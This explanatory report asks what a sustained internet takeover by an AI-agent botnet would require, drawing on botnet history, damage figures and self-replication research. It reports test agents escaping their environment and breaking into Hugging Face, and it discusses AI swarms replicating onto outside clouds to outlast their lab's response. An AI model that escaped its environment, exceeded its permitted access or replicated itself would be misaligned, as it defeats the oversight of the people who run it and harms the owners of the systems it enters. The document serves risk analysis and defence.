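# What a sustained takeover of internet-connected systems by an AI-directed botnet would require

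## What is an AI-directed botnet, and what would taking over the internet mean?

A botnet is a set of computers or other devices that someone runs remotely without their owners' consent. Criminals have built botnets since the early days of the internet to send spam, spread malicious software and flood websites with traffic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised the prospect of a botnet run by a swarm of AI agents instead of criminals. AI agents are AI models connected to tools so that they can carry out many steps towards a goal on their own. Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months, which means between March and September 2027, a swarm might have the means of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

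The sentence is more guarded than many of the headlines that followed it. Amodei introduces it with "it's my worry" and describes what a swarm could do, without predicting that one will do it. He starts from an incident in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei says the economic damage was minimal, but he reasons that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment (a tendency to act against its developers' intentions) could have done catastrophic damage, and that capability is growing fast enough to reach that level within a year. His argument assumes that stronger models will keep misbehaving in the same way, and he supports this by citing similar, less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic. It also assumes that enough hacking skill is sufficient to take over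 the internet, and security specialists objected to this second assumption.

In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) collected their early replies for the news site Axios. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security firm iVerify, thought a takeover of the entire internet was nearly impossible and said "the more useful question is what 'take over' means operationally". Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, said anyone can assert any number of science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how to get from the concept to reality. Dhamani's question has to come first, because nobody can lay out the steps to a takeover without defining it.

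Anthropic gave Notch a partial answer on 12 October, in a post about small AI models that copy themselves across household devices. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) described the post as apparently the first attempt to explain how the takeover might happen. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was worried, however, about a self-copying program that could improvise ways into devices.

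### How a botnet works, and what AI adds

Standard definitions assume that a person controls the botnet. NIST's *Botnet*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes criminals breaching several users' computers and organising them into a network they can manage remotely. Each captured machine is a bot, and IEEE's *Botnet* adds that it keeps working normally as far as its owner can see. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an explainer on a Chinese news site, describes four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices. The US Department of Justice announced joint action against them with German and Canadian authorities on 19 March 2026. Most of the infected devices were cameras, digital video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, which are classed as IoT devices, meaning internet-connected devices other than general-purpose computers. The operators sold other criminals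 the use of the machines, which took part in hundreds of thousands of attacks.

In an AI-directed botnet, AI agents do the operators' work: they choose the targets, adapt to them and issue the orders.

Any botnet needs a way to grow. Some grow through a worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Older worms such as WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017, relied on weaknesses their makers had picked in advance, so machine owners could stop them by fixing those weaknesses. A botnet also needs command and control, the channels through which its machines receive orders and report back. If defenders seize or disable those channels (a takedown), the software may remain on every bot with nobody able to direct it.

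An intruder who gets into a machine may not control it. Intruders often start with very little privilege, which is what an account or program is permitted to do on a system. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran their own code on dozens of servers but gained root access, the highest level of privilege, on only one. Some accounts give control of many machines at once because they belong to a management system, which is software administrators use for this purpose, such as an update service or a cloud provider's console.

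An AI-directed botnet also needs computers that can run its AI model. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download that file. Running a model to produce output is called inference, and engineers measure its speed in tokens, or word fragments, per second. Inference uses memory and computing power at every step of an agent's work. A conventional bot uses so little of either while waiting for orders that it can run on a cheap camera, but an agent that has to work out its next move needs a capable computer somewhere.

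### An internet without an owner

No one owns the internet as a whole. Tens of thousands of organisations, including telephone companies, universities, cloud firms and governments, run their own networks and agree to carry one another's traffic. Each has administrators who decide what equipment to buy, whom to let in and when to disconnect something. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the internet has no central switch and that its designers meant it to survive the loss of any part. He adds that billions of devices connect through millions of routers, with different manufacturers and operating systems, and that "that diversity is a defense". An attacker who has learnt to break into one maker's cameras knows little about breaking into another maker's, and less about breaking into a bank's servers.

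Misra's argument is strongest against an attacker who takes over machines one at a time, and weaker where separate networks depend on the same services. Networks use a common routing protocol to exchange information about which addresses each can reach. Nearly everyone depends on the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Many companies rent computers from the same few cloud providers and get updates from the same few software makers. Whether a takeover seems absurd or only difficult therefore depends largely on what the attacker is supposed to have taken over.

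### What "take over" could mean

In the literal sense, a botnet has taken over the internet when it controls a large share of the devices connected to it. Amodei's sentence gives no threshold short of "entire". The internet has several billion devices, so the 3 million in the botnets of March 2026 would be less than 0.3 per cent of them. The number of devices is also a poor guide to a botnet's power, since a million cameras can overwhelm a website with traffic without being able to read a single bank account.

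Takeover might instead mean control of the systems that many others depend on, such as routing, naming, cloud platforms and software updates. An attacker would then need far fewer machines, but they would be much better defended. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that a swarm could do harm worldwide by breaking into just a few companies whose software is widely used. In 2024, a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* cites the incident as evidence of dependence on a handful of companies. Because it was an accident, it doesn't show whether an intruder would have kept control of the update service once the firm's engineers started looking.

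The least demanding version of a takeover is the ability to disrupt services at will. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, argued to Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack need not reach the whole internet to be a disaster. But an outage by itself is no evidence that someone controls the system that failed, because large outages also happen without an attacker. In November 2026, Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase all suffered disruptions. The US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible, but also said he was 98 per cent certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks.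 The explanations IBTimes UK reported were a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

Much of the disagreement in September arose because people had different outcomes in mind. Dhamani and Misra doubted that a botnet could take over the whole internet, while Madduluri and Nelson defended a more limited claim, so both sides may well be right. Amodei's damage figure fits either outcome, because a long enough disruption could cost hundreds of billions of dollars even if most machines stayed under their owners' control. But his phrase "persistent botnet" suggests machines that the attacker captures and keeps.

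Control is sustained, in any useful sense, if it survives the first organised attempts to remove it. This requirement makes every version of a takeover harder. A botnet that holds a share of devices must capture new ones at least as fast as owners clean, replace or unplug infected ones. An intruder inside a cloud or update provider must stay hidden from the provider's staff or keep them locked out, although the staff know the system better and have physical access to the hardware. An attacker who wants to disrupt services month after month must keep finding new openings, because defenders learn from each attack which one to close.

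### Who or what gives the orders

AI can play very different parts in an attack, and the differences decide who can stop it.

A criminal or spy with an AI assistant is at one end of the range. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) describes a campaign in which hackers backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did most of the work, making several requests a second at its peak, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic noticed the campaign and banned the accounts over the following ten days. People had launched the operation, and they depended on a company that could cut them off. Some malicious users have since tried to avoid that dependence. Sabin reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen them move to open-weight models after running into Claude's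 safeguards. Such an operation becomes an AI-directed botnet only when the people let the AI choose the targets as well as do the work.

Agents that run on a laboratory's or a provider's own computers are a different case, and the Hugging Face incident is an example. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) describes agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation, with safeguards reduced so that testers could see their full hacking ability. No outsider had told them to attack Hugging Face. Commentators disagree about how much the incident reveals about rogue AI. Misra told Gulf News that the agents did exactly what their training rewarded, inside a very lax test environment, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the incident negligence. The agents' location matters more than their motive for the feasibility of a botnet,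 because the laboratory owns the computers and can switch them off, but only if it notices the problem. OpenAI detected the unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

To keep running after its laboratory responded, a swarm would have to run somewhere else. In Gulf News, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described one way this could happen. An AI system could arrange to run on an outside cloud service, where the people paying for the hardware may not know it is there, and spread from that base.

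An AI agent that can set up working copies of itself on other machines is a replicator. A weight-based replicator carries its own model. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a laboratory worm of this kind, which runs open-weight models on the machines it captures and works out a separate attack for each new target. An API-based replicator instead sends its questions to a commercial provider's model over the internet, so it has much less to copy. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, notes that agents of the OpenClaw type, which run on a free software framework, consist of a few text files. But an API-based replicator depends on a company that can refuse service. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that the need for models and computing power is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

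These arrangements can be combined. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's view that a realistic worst case would combine different models, hardware and methods of replication. A swarm might start in a laboratory, pay for its next computers with stolen money and keep captured TV boxes in reserve. Its weak point, and the people able to act against it, would then change from one stage to the next.

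### Five conditions

Whichever version of takeover is in question, an AI-directed botnet that is to last has to meet five conditions.

1. It must break into systems that differ widely in make, software and defences. A method that works on a single product stops where that product's market ends.
2. It must gain enough privilege to control what it has entered. Without that, it has a foothold that it may be unable to use or keep.
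3. The AI must run somewhere, at a useful speed and for as long as the operation lasts. If inference stops, what remains is at best a conventional botnet that nobody is steering.
4. The machines must stay coordinated while defenders remove parts of the network. Otherwise a takedown leaves a scatter of separate infections.
5. It must hold its machines, or replace them, while owners carry out remediation (removing the intruder and closing the way it came in) and governments and companies act together.

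A swarm would have to meet all five conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that it had a four in five chance of meeting each one, and that the chances were independent. Its chance of meeting all five would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. Real chances are not independent, which improves the swarm's odds, because a model that can break into unfamiliar systems is probably also good at gaining privilege on them. Strength in one condition can also make up for weakness in another, as when very fast capture offsets heavy losses. But capturing machines faster does not help a swarm if its only source of inference is a provider that has closed its account.

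The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has used similar reasoning for self-replication. Its test suite RepliBench, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides the problem into obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, copying the model onto new computers and persisting there. According to UK AISI, a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but one that can do them all may still fail when it has to do them in sequence. In Anthropic's October experiments, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers that make up the weights) managed many of the separate steps but could not reliably finish the whole process. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, and stronger models did finish it in simplified tests from which Anthropic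 had removed some of the security steps.

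## How large have botnets been, how long have they lasted and what damage have they done?

The largest botnets of recent years have held a few million devices, perhaps ten million, out of the tens of billions now connected. The only malicious program that may have reached a tenth of the internet is a worm released in November 1988 by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University. The network then had about 60,000 computers, and the worm is said to have infected 6,000 of them. That figure is uncertain, because the programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later wrote that someone had guessed the size of the network and then guessed that the worm had infected ten per cent of it.

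The table compares the Morris worm with eight later cases. CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego, and its academic partners measured Code Red and Slammer. The US Justice Department published the figure for 911 S5, and Google published the one for BADBOX 2.0. Estimates for Conficker differ so much that only the order of magnitude is reliable.

| Name and first appearance | Kind of machine | Peak size | Speed of growth | Lifetime | How it ended |
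|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | University and research computers running Unix | About 6,000 (a guess) | Most of its spread within a day | Days | Administrators removed it and fixed the flaws |
| Code Red, 2001 | Windows web servers | About 359,000 | Doubled every 37 minutes | Main outbreak under a day; later versions followed | Its own code stopped the spread on a set date |
| Slammer, 2003 | Windows database servers | At least 75,000 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first | Main outbreak hours | Network operators blocked its traffic; owners restarted and patched machines |
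| Conficker, 2008 | Windows PCs | Several million | Millions within months | More than six years | An industry group cut off its operators in 2009, but infections remained |
| Mirai, 2016 | Cameras, video recorders, home routers | About 600,000 | Doubled every 75 minutes at first | Variants still active in 2026 | Shrank after fixes; its makers pleaded guilty |
| 911 S5, 2014 | Home Windows PCs | 19 million addresses over its life; number of PCs unknown | No published measurement | About ten years, with a break | International takedown and arrest in May 2024 |
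| BADBOX 2.0, disclosed 2025 | Cheap Android TV boxes, tablets, projectors | More than 10 million | No reliable measurement | More than a year | Companies disrupted parts of it in 2025; no complete takedown |
| Aisuru, late 2024 | Routers, cameras, video recorders | 1 to 4 million (estimate) | Record attacks within months | About 16 months | Authorities seized its servers in March 2026 |
| Kimwolf, 2025 | Android TV boxes, photo frames, cameras | 1 to 2 million | Over a million within months | About seven months | Same seizure; arrest of the alleged operator in May 2026 |

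The three oldest entries were worms that spread quickly but weren't part of a botnet, so nobody could send new orders to the copies. Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It could then spread little further because it depended on one flaw in one family of database software.

A botnet can last a long time without being large. In September 2026 police and security companies shut down Sality, which had run since 2003. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes its survival to a peer-to-peer design, in which bots pass orders to one another, leaving no central server to seize. According to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*, Sality had just over 15,000 machines at the end.

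### Why the counts mislead

Researchers who study a botnet from outside mostly see internet addresses, which are an unreliable measure of how many machines it has. Home internet providers assign addresses temporarily, so a single infected camera can appear under many of them in a few months. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports Mirai probes from 55.4 million addresses in seven months, about ninety times the botnet's peak of about 600,000 machines.

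The longer IP addresses are counted, the more the total overstates a botnet's size. Cybersecurity Help's *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies* reports about 12 million addresses a week for a botnet of some 2 million devices, or about six addresses per device. Counting addresses can also understate the size, because all the devices in a household usually share one public address and may look like a single machine.

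This matters most for 911 S5. Its 19 million addresses accumulated over years, and the Justice Department said only that they belonged to "millions" of computers. The botnet would have had about 3 million machines at Kimwolf's ratio of addresses to machines, and about 200,000 at Mirai's. Neither ratio necessarily applies to home PCs, but the estimates vary so widely that 19 million is not a reliable count of the computers its operator controlled.

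Reported sizes also differ in whether they count every machine a botnet has ever infected or only those it holds at one moment. Mirai's software disappeared when a device restarted, so operators could capture a camera, lose it and capture it again. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) gives a total of more than three million devices for Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets. (A DDoS, or distributed denial-of-service, attack floods a target with traffic from many machines at once.) The wording suggests a running total, so the number under control on any given day was probably lower. Companies that watched these botnets closely could give only wide ranges. Cloudflare, which protects more than a fifth of the web against such attacks, estimated that Aisuru alone had between 1 and 4 million machines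 in the third quarter of 2025. Akamai, which also provides DDoS protection, gave the same range for Aisuru and Kimwolf together.

All these botnets are small compared with the internet. The market research firm IoT Analytics expected about 21 billion connected IoT devices by the end of 2025, not counting phones or computers. BADBOX 2.0, with ten million devices, would be about 0.05 per cent of that. 911 S5 would be 0.09 per cent, even if every one of its addresses had been a separate machine. An operator who wanted one per cent would need some 210 million devices, 21 times as many as BADBOX 2.0. A literal takeover of most of the internet's devices would therefore require a botnet at least several hundred times larger than any so far.

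### Mirai: 600,000 devices with factory passwords

Mirai took little skill to build. It broke into cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords that their owners had never changed. Antonakakis and colleagues followed its spread from August 2016 to February 2017 with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million addresses on which they recorded unsolicited probes. They also used decoy devices, records of domain name lookups and logs from the victims of attacks. Because infected machines' addresses change, they counted the machines searching for new victims at the start of each hour.

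The first search came from a single rented server on 1 August. The botnet itself appeared about three hours later, and 834 devices began searching within a minute. Mirai had 11,000 devices after ten minutes and about 64,500 after 20 hours. It grew more slowly than Code Red had 15 years earlier. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the devices' weak hardware, the low success rate of guessing passwords, and a bottleneck at the servers that installed the software.

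Through September the botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It grew again on 26 November, when one variant began exploiting a flaw in the remote management of home routers, and briefly reached 600,000. Many of the new infections were in Europe. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had lost service, sent its routers a fix, and the number of infections fell. By the end of February about 100,000 infected devices remained. The decline was steepest in a few networks. Telefónica Colombia, which had once had the most infections, lost 98.5 per cent of them. Antonakakis and colleagues infer from this that some network operators had intervened, although they had no direct evidence of what the operators did.

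Mirai is a partial counterexample to Vishal Misra's argument, made to CBS News, that the internet's diversity protects it. Its victims included products from Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco and other manufacturers, with different hardware and software, but many had the same weakness in how their makers set passwords, so one simple method worked on all of those. The method did not work on well-run servers, and the captured devices had little power. Most of the bots searched for victims at an estimated rate below 250 bytes per second, while Slammer's machines had managed about 6,000 times as much.

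No single person ever controlled all 600,000 devices. On 30 September someone published Mirai's source code, and other criminals made their own versions. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* describes dozens of variants, whose makers copied one another's strategies. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 separate groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. The operators also fought each other. Mirai removed rival infections from the devices it entered, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control-server addresses under observation.

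One of these groups caused the best-known outage. Dyn, an American company, ran the domain name service for many large websites. On 21 October 2016 the group issued 23 attack commands against Dyn over about six hours. Users had trouble reaching Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter, although the group had not broken into any of those companies. In a sample from Dyn of about 107,000 attacking addresses, 71 per cent matched known Mirai infections, so machines not infected with Mirai may also have been used.

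The attacker was probably targeting gaming services, and Antonakakis and colleagues conclude that the wider outage was likely a side effect. The addresses under attack at Dyn served Sony's PlayStation network, and the same group was attacking Xbox Live and other gaming services at the time. This case is important for the least demanding version of takeover, the power to disrupt services. The operator had only part of a botnet of cameras and routers, but the attack disrupted many sites because so many companies depended on Dyn.

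### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Criminals were still building on Mirai's design ten years later. According to *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026), on the journalist Brian Krebs's site KrebsOnSecurity, the Aisuru botnet appeared in late 2024 and was setting records for the size of its DDoS attacks by mid-2025. In October 2025 its operators used it to seed a variant called Kimwolf, though other researchers have traced Kimwolf back to August. Older IoT botnets mostly infected devices that anyone on the internet could reach, but Kimwolf's new way of spreading let it also infect devices inside home networks, which owners and manufacturers had assumed were safe behind the router.

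That opened up a large supply of machines nobody had yet captured. Kimwolf mainly infected Android devices, such as cheap TV boxes. Most infections were in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. SecurityWeek's *‘Kimwolf’ Android Botnet Ensnares 1.8 Million Devices* reported that XLab, a Chinese security research group, had counted 1.8 million infected devices. The security start-up Synthient counted more than 2 million, and Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026), describing the criminal charges, gives more than one million. The operators earned money by renting out attacks, selling access to victims' home internet connections and faking app installations.

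Their floods were far larger than Mirai's. Mirai's attack on Krebs's site in September 2016 reached 623 gigabits per second, a record for that site. Aisuru reached 29.7 terabits per second in the third quarter of 2025, and a later attack reached 31.4 terabits, about 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs's site. The Hacker News (2026) dates the later attack to November 2025 and says it lasted 35 seconds. Cloudflare's systems detected and blocked it automatically.

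The record flood of 2025 did much less visible harm than the one against Dyn in 2016, because defences had grown faster than the botnets. Cloudflare says its network can carry 500 terabits per second, and the record attack would fill about 6 per cent of that. Cloudflare sells this protection, so it has reason to stress both the danger and its own capacity, but the comparison still shows why the biggest botnet cannot overwhelm the biggest networks. Smaller targets are much more exposed. Cloudflare (2026) says that 100 gigabits per second can knock most unprotected data centres offline. The record attack's traffic, divided evenly, would have been enough to do that to about 300 of them.

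On 2 January 2026, before any police action, Synthient publicly disclosed the weakness that Kimwolf used to spread, and the botnet's growth slowed somewhat. But other criminals copied the method and began to compete for the same devices. The joint American, Canadian and German action of 19 March targeted Aisuru, Kimwolf and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad. US investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers that the operators used for command and control. The Hacker News' *Global DDoS Attacks* (2026) lists the companies that helped, among them Amazon Web Services, Google and QiAnXin, the Chinese company that XLab is part of.

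Two months later, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa. US prosecutors accuse him of running Kimwolf and want to extradite him. KrebsOnSecurity, which had named him in February, reports that he did little to separate his criminal identity from his real one. Several people familiar with the investigation told Krebs that the other main suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany. If the accusations are right, two young people built one of the most powerful botnets on record. That makes it more plausible that AI agents could do the same work, but it also means the police could end the operation by finding the people behind it.

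The number of very large floods rose after the March seizures. Cloudflare blocked about 130 attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second, which began less than two weeks after the police action. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, and Cloudflare suggests in its report for that quarter that the March operation may explain the decline. The delay makes this doubtful, since the number first rose sixfold after the seizures, and 251 is still nearly twice the first-quarter figure. New botnets called Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot had appeared by the third quarter. In August alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classed as Mirai, about a fifth of everything it blocked at that level of the network in the whole quarter.

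The authorities broke up particular botnets, but the vulnerable devices and the methods remained available to others. A swarm of agents would face the same competition for devices. Its own control over them would also have to last, and it would gain nothing from botnets persisting as a class.

### Botnets that rent out home connections

911 S5 and BADBOX 2.0 grew larger, or at least appeared to, without relying on break-ins. The operators of 911 S5 put their software into free programs that promised users a private internet connection. People installed these programs themselves, and the operators sold customers the right to send traffic through the users' home connections. This service, called a residential proxy, makes a criminal's traffic appear to come from a household in another country. US prosecutors charged a Chinese citizen, Yunhe Wang, with running the botnet and said he received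 about $99 million from selling access.

According to the FBI, some devices in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet carried malicious software when buyers took them out of the box, and others picked it up from apps during set-up. The security firm HUMAN counted about one million infected devices in March 2025. When Google sued the unnamed operators in July, it put the number above ten million. The two companies may have counted differently, so the difference is not reliable evidence of growth.

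Owners have little reason to suspect a device that still works as a TV box, and a proxy service makes more money the longer it goes unnoticed. That helps explain why 911 S5 lasted for years, while Kimwolf, which drew attention with record attacks, lasted for months. Proxy botnets can also supply machines to botnets that draw more attention. In July 2026 the FBI and Google took down the NetNut proxy network and the Popa botnet. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) links both to device infections by Mirai variants.

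911 S5 also did more financial damage than any of the DDoS floods. US authorities traced 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims to its addresses, with a confirmed loss of more than $5.9 billion from pandemic relief programmes. The botnet's customers committed the fraud, using it to hide their locations. By comparison, the Justice Department said that some victims of the four DDoS botnets had lost tens of thousands of dollars, and later said that some Kimwolf victims had lost more than $1 million.

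### Does great harm need great size?

The two most expensive outbreaks of malicious software in the past decade involved fewer machines than several of these botnets. In May 2017, WannaCry encrypted files on roughly 200,000 to 300,000 Windows computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to release them. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health service trusts, and the Department of Health later estimated that this cost the health service £92 million. The risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated the worldwide loss at $4 billion, a widely quoted figure. WannaCry spread for only a few hours before a researcher accidentally triggered a switch in its code that stopped it.

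NotPetya followed in June 2017. US prosecutors have charged officers of Russian military intelligence with creating it. The attackers broke into the maker of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used, and distributed NotPetya through the program's updates. It then spread inside the networks of international firms with offices in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their data. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers and reported losses of $250 million to $300 million, or about $5,000 to $6,000 per machine.

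A shipping company's ports and ships cannot work without its computers, so each computer is worth far more to its owner than any camera in Mirai was. An attacker can therefore do more damage with 49,000 computers like these than with a million TV boxes.

Amodei's figure is well outside this record, though it is not absurd as an estimate of what could happen. "Hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, about twenty times the White House estimate for NotPetya. In 2019 a research project that included the insurance market Lloyd's of London modelled a ransomware worm that encrypted 30 million devices at 600,000 businesses within a day. It estimated the damage at $85 billion to $193 billion, so Amodei's lower bound is slightly above its worst case. Those estimates depend on assumptions about how fast companies recover and how much business they lose for good, which no event has tested.

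His figure also fits badly with his own phrase "persistent botnet". NotPetya and WannaCry were so costly because they made computers unusable, and an unusable computer cannot serve as a bot. An operator who wants to keep machines must leave them working, as the operators of 911 S5 did, and then the damage comes from fraud, theft, extortion or floods of traffic. A swarm could hold machines for months and destroy their data at the end, but it would then lose the botnet. Damage on NotPetya's scale is therefore not evidence that the attacker could have kept control.

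Rahul Madduluri of Doppel and Jack Nelson of Ivanti do not think a swarm needs that much control. Madduluri told Sabin that "persistent swarms can actually cause many billions in damage today", and Nelson said a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". Two attacks in 2017 support their main point. NotPetya's makers reached companies around the world through one small software supplier, which is close to the route Madduluri has in mind. WannaCry did billions of dollars of damage even though a design flaw let one person stop it.

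Both men work for companies that sell security products and gain from customers' fear of such attacks, which is a reason for caution. But it doesn't settle the matter, because Numa Dhamani of iVerify and Greg Notch of Expel, who doubted Amodei's scenario, also work for security companies. The weaker part of Madduluri's claim is the word "today". People directed the state attacks that caused the losses of 2017, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did minimal economic damage by Amodei's own account. A limited intrusion has caused billions in damage before, and agents might well manage the same, but no swarm of agents has done so yet.

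## What would it take to break into enough different systems?

An attacker can capture a device only if the attacker can reach it over a network, the device has a weakness the attacker can use, and the attempt to use that weakness works. Each condition rules out some of the devices that met the previous ones, so an attacker who does fairly well on all three can still capture only a very small share of the devices on the internet.

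### Reach, weakness and success

Strangers on the internet cannot contact most home devices directly. A home router normally uses address translation, which gives the whole household one public address and records which device started each exchange. The router drops any incoming message that doesn't belong to a recorded exchange, because it has no device to send it to. This blocking is a side effect of address translation. A firewall blocks connections deliberately, refusing any that its owner's rules don't allow. Many organisations also use segmentation, dividing the internal network so that a receptionist's computer, for example, cannot connect to the payroll server.

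These barriers work mainly against outsiders. A captured TV box is already behind the router and can contact a laptop or printer on the same network. People also let attackers in by opening an attachment or typing a password into a fake page. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* summarises the annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which traced 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations to four kinds of entry: exploiting applications open to the public, sending deceptive messages (phishing), misusing valid accounts and exploiting remote services. Phishing and account misuse don't require a software flaw.

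Attackers soon find almost any device exposed to the internet, although they still have to break into it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs tens of thousands of decoys that imitate commonly attacked systems. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that the median time before an attacker first contacted a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and that the fastest contact came after 87 seconds.

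The weakness may be a flaw in the software, a careless setting or, as with Mirai, a factory password. An attempt to exploit it can still fail, for example because the attacker's code was written for a slightly different version of the software or because a security program blocks it.

### Why a worm with one exploit runs out of machines

An exploit is code or a method that uses a particular flaw to gain access to a system. A classic worm carries one or a few exploits and can infect only machines with a matching flaw. The number of such machines therefore limits how far the worm can spread. Spreading faster, as Slammer did, only brings it to that limit sooner.

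Fixing a flaw reduces the number of systems an attacker can break into through it, but many owners are slow to install the fix. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya had been available for months before either attack.

Differences between systems can also stop a worm long before it reaches every machine it can attack. A worm keeps growing only if each captured machine captures more than one other, on average. Suppose a worm can attack only cameras, and each captured camera captures 0.7 others before its owner restarts or fixes it. A hundred infected cameras lead to 70 more, then 49, and the outbreak dies out after infecting about 330 in all. Now suppose the worm can also attack home computers, which capture each other at the same rate, and each captured machine also captures 0.4 of the other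 kind. Each machine then leads to 1.1 more, so the outbreak grows by a tenth with every generation, although neither the cameras nor the computers could have sustained it alone.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) models a similar case, though it covers harmful instructions spreading between AI agents rather than break-ins to devices, and its numbers are illustrative. In the model, the instructions die out if they can spread only within each of two classes of system. If they can also spread between the classes, each generation of infections is 1.092 times the size of the last. Isolating the systems and limiting what persists in them lowers that factor to 0.381, so the spread dies out.

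Both examples suggest that diversity protects the internet best when attackers have to specialise. An attacker who can break into two kinds of system gains more than they would from two separate outbreaks.

### An illustrative sum

The percentages in this example are invented to show how the filters combine. Suppose there are 20 billion connected devices and an attacker can reach 10 per cent of them, or 2 billion. If the attacker has a usable exploit for 5 per cent of those, 100 million remain. If half the attempts work, the attacker captures 50 million devices, which is 0.25 per cent of the total and five times the size of BADBOX 2.0.

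The table shows what happens if the attacker gets better at one filter at a time, and then at all three.

| Case (all shares invented) | Reachable | Exploitable | Attempts that work | Devices captured | Share of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 5% | 50% | 50 million | 0.25% |
| Every attempt works | 10% | 5% | 100% | 100 million | 0.5% |
| Three times the reach | 30% | 5% | 50% | 150 million | 0.75% |
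| Many flaws instead of one | 10% | 64% | 50% | 640 million | 3.2% |
| All three improvements | 30% | 64% | 100% | 3.8 billion | 19% |

An adaptive AI would probably change the exploitable share more than any other factor. A worm with one exploit can infect only devices that have one particular flaw, whereas an agent that studies each device can use whatever flaws it finds. The 64 per cent in the table comes from assuming that 20 different flaws each affect 5 per cent of devices, independently of one another. The chance that a device has none of them is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent, so about 64 per cent of devices have at least one. In practice the gain would be smaller, because flaws are concentrated in some devices. A router that nobody has updated for five years may have a dozen, while a regularly updated phone may have almost none.

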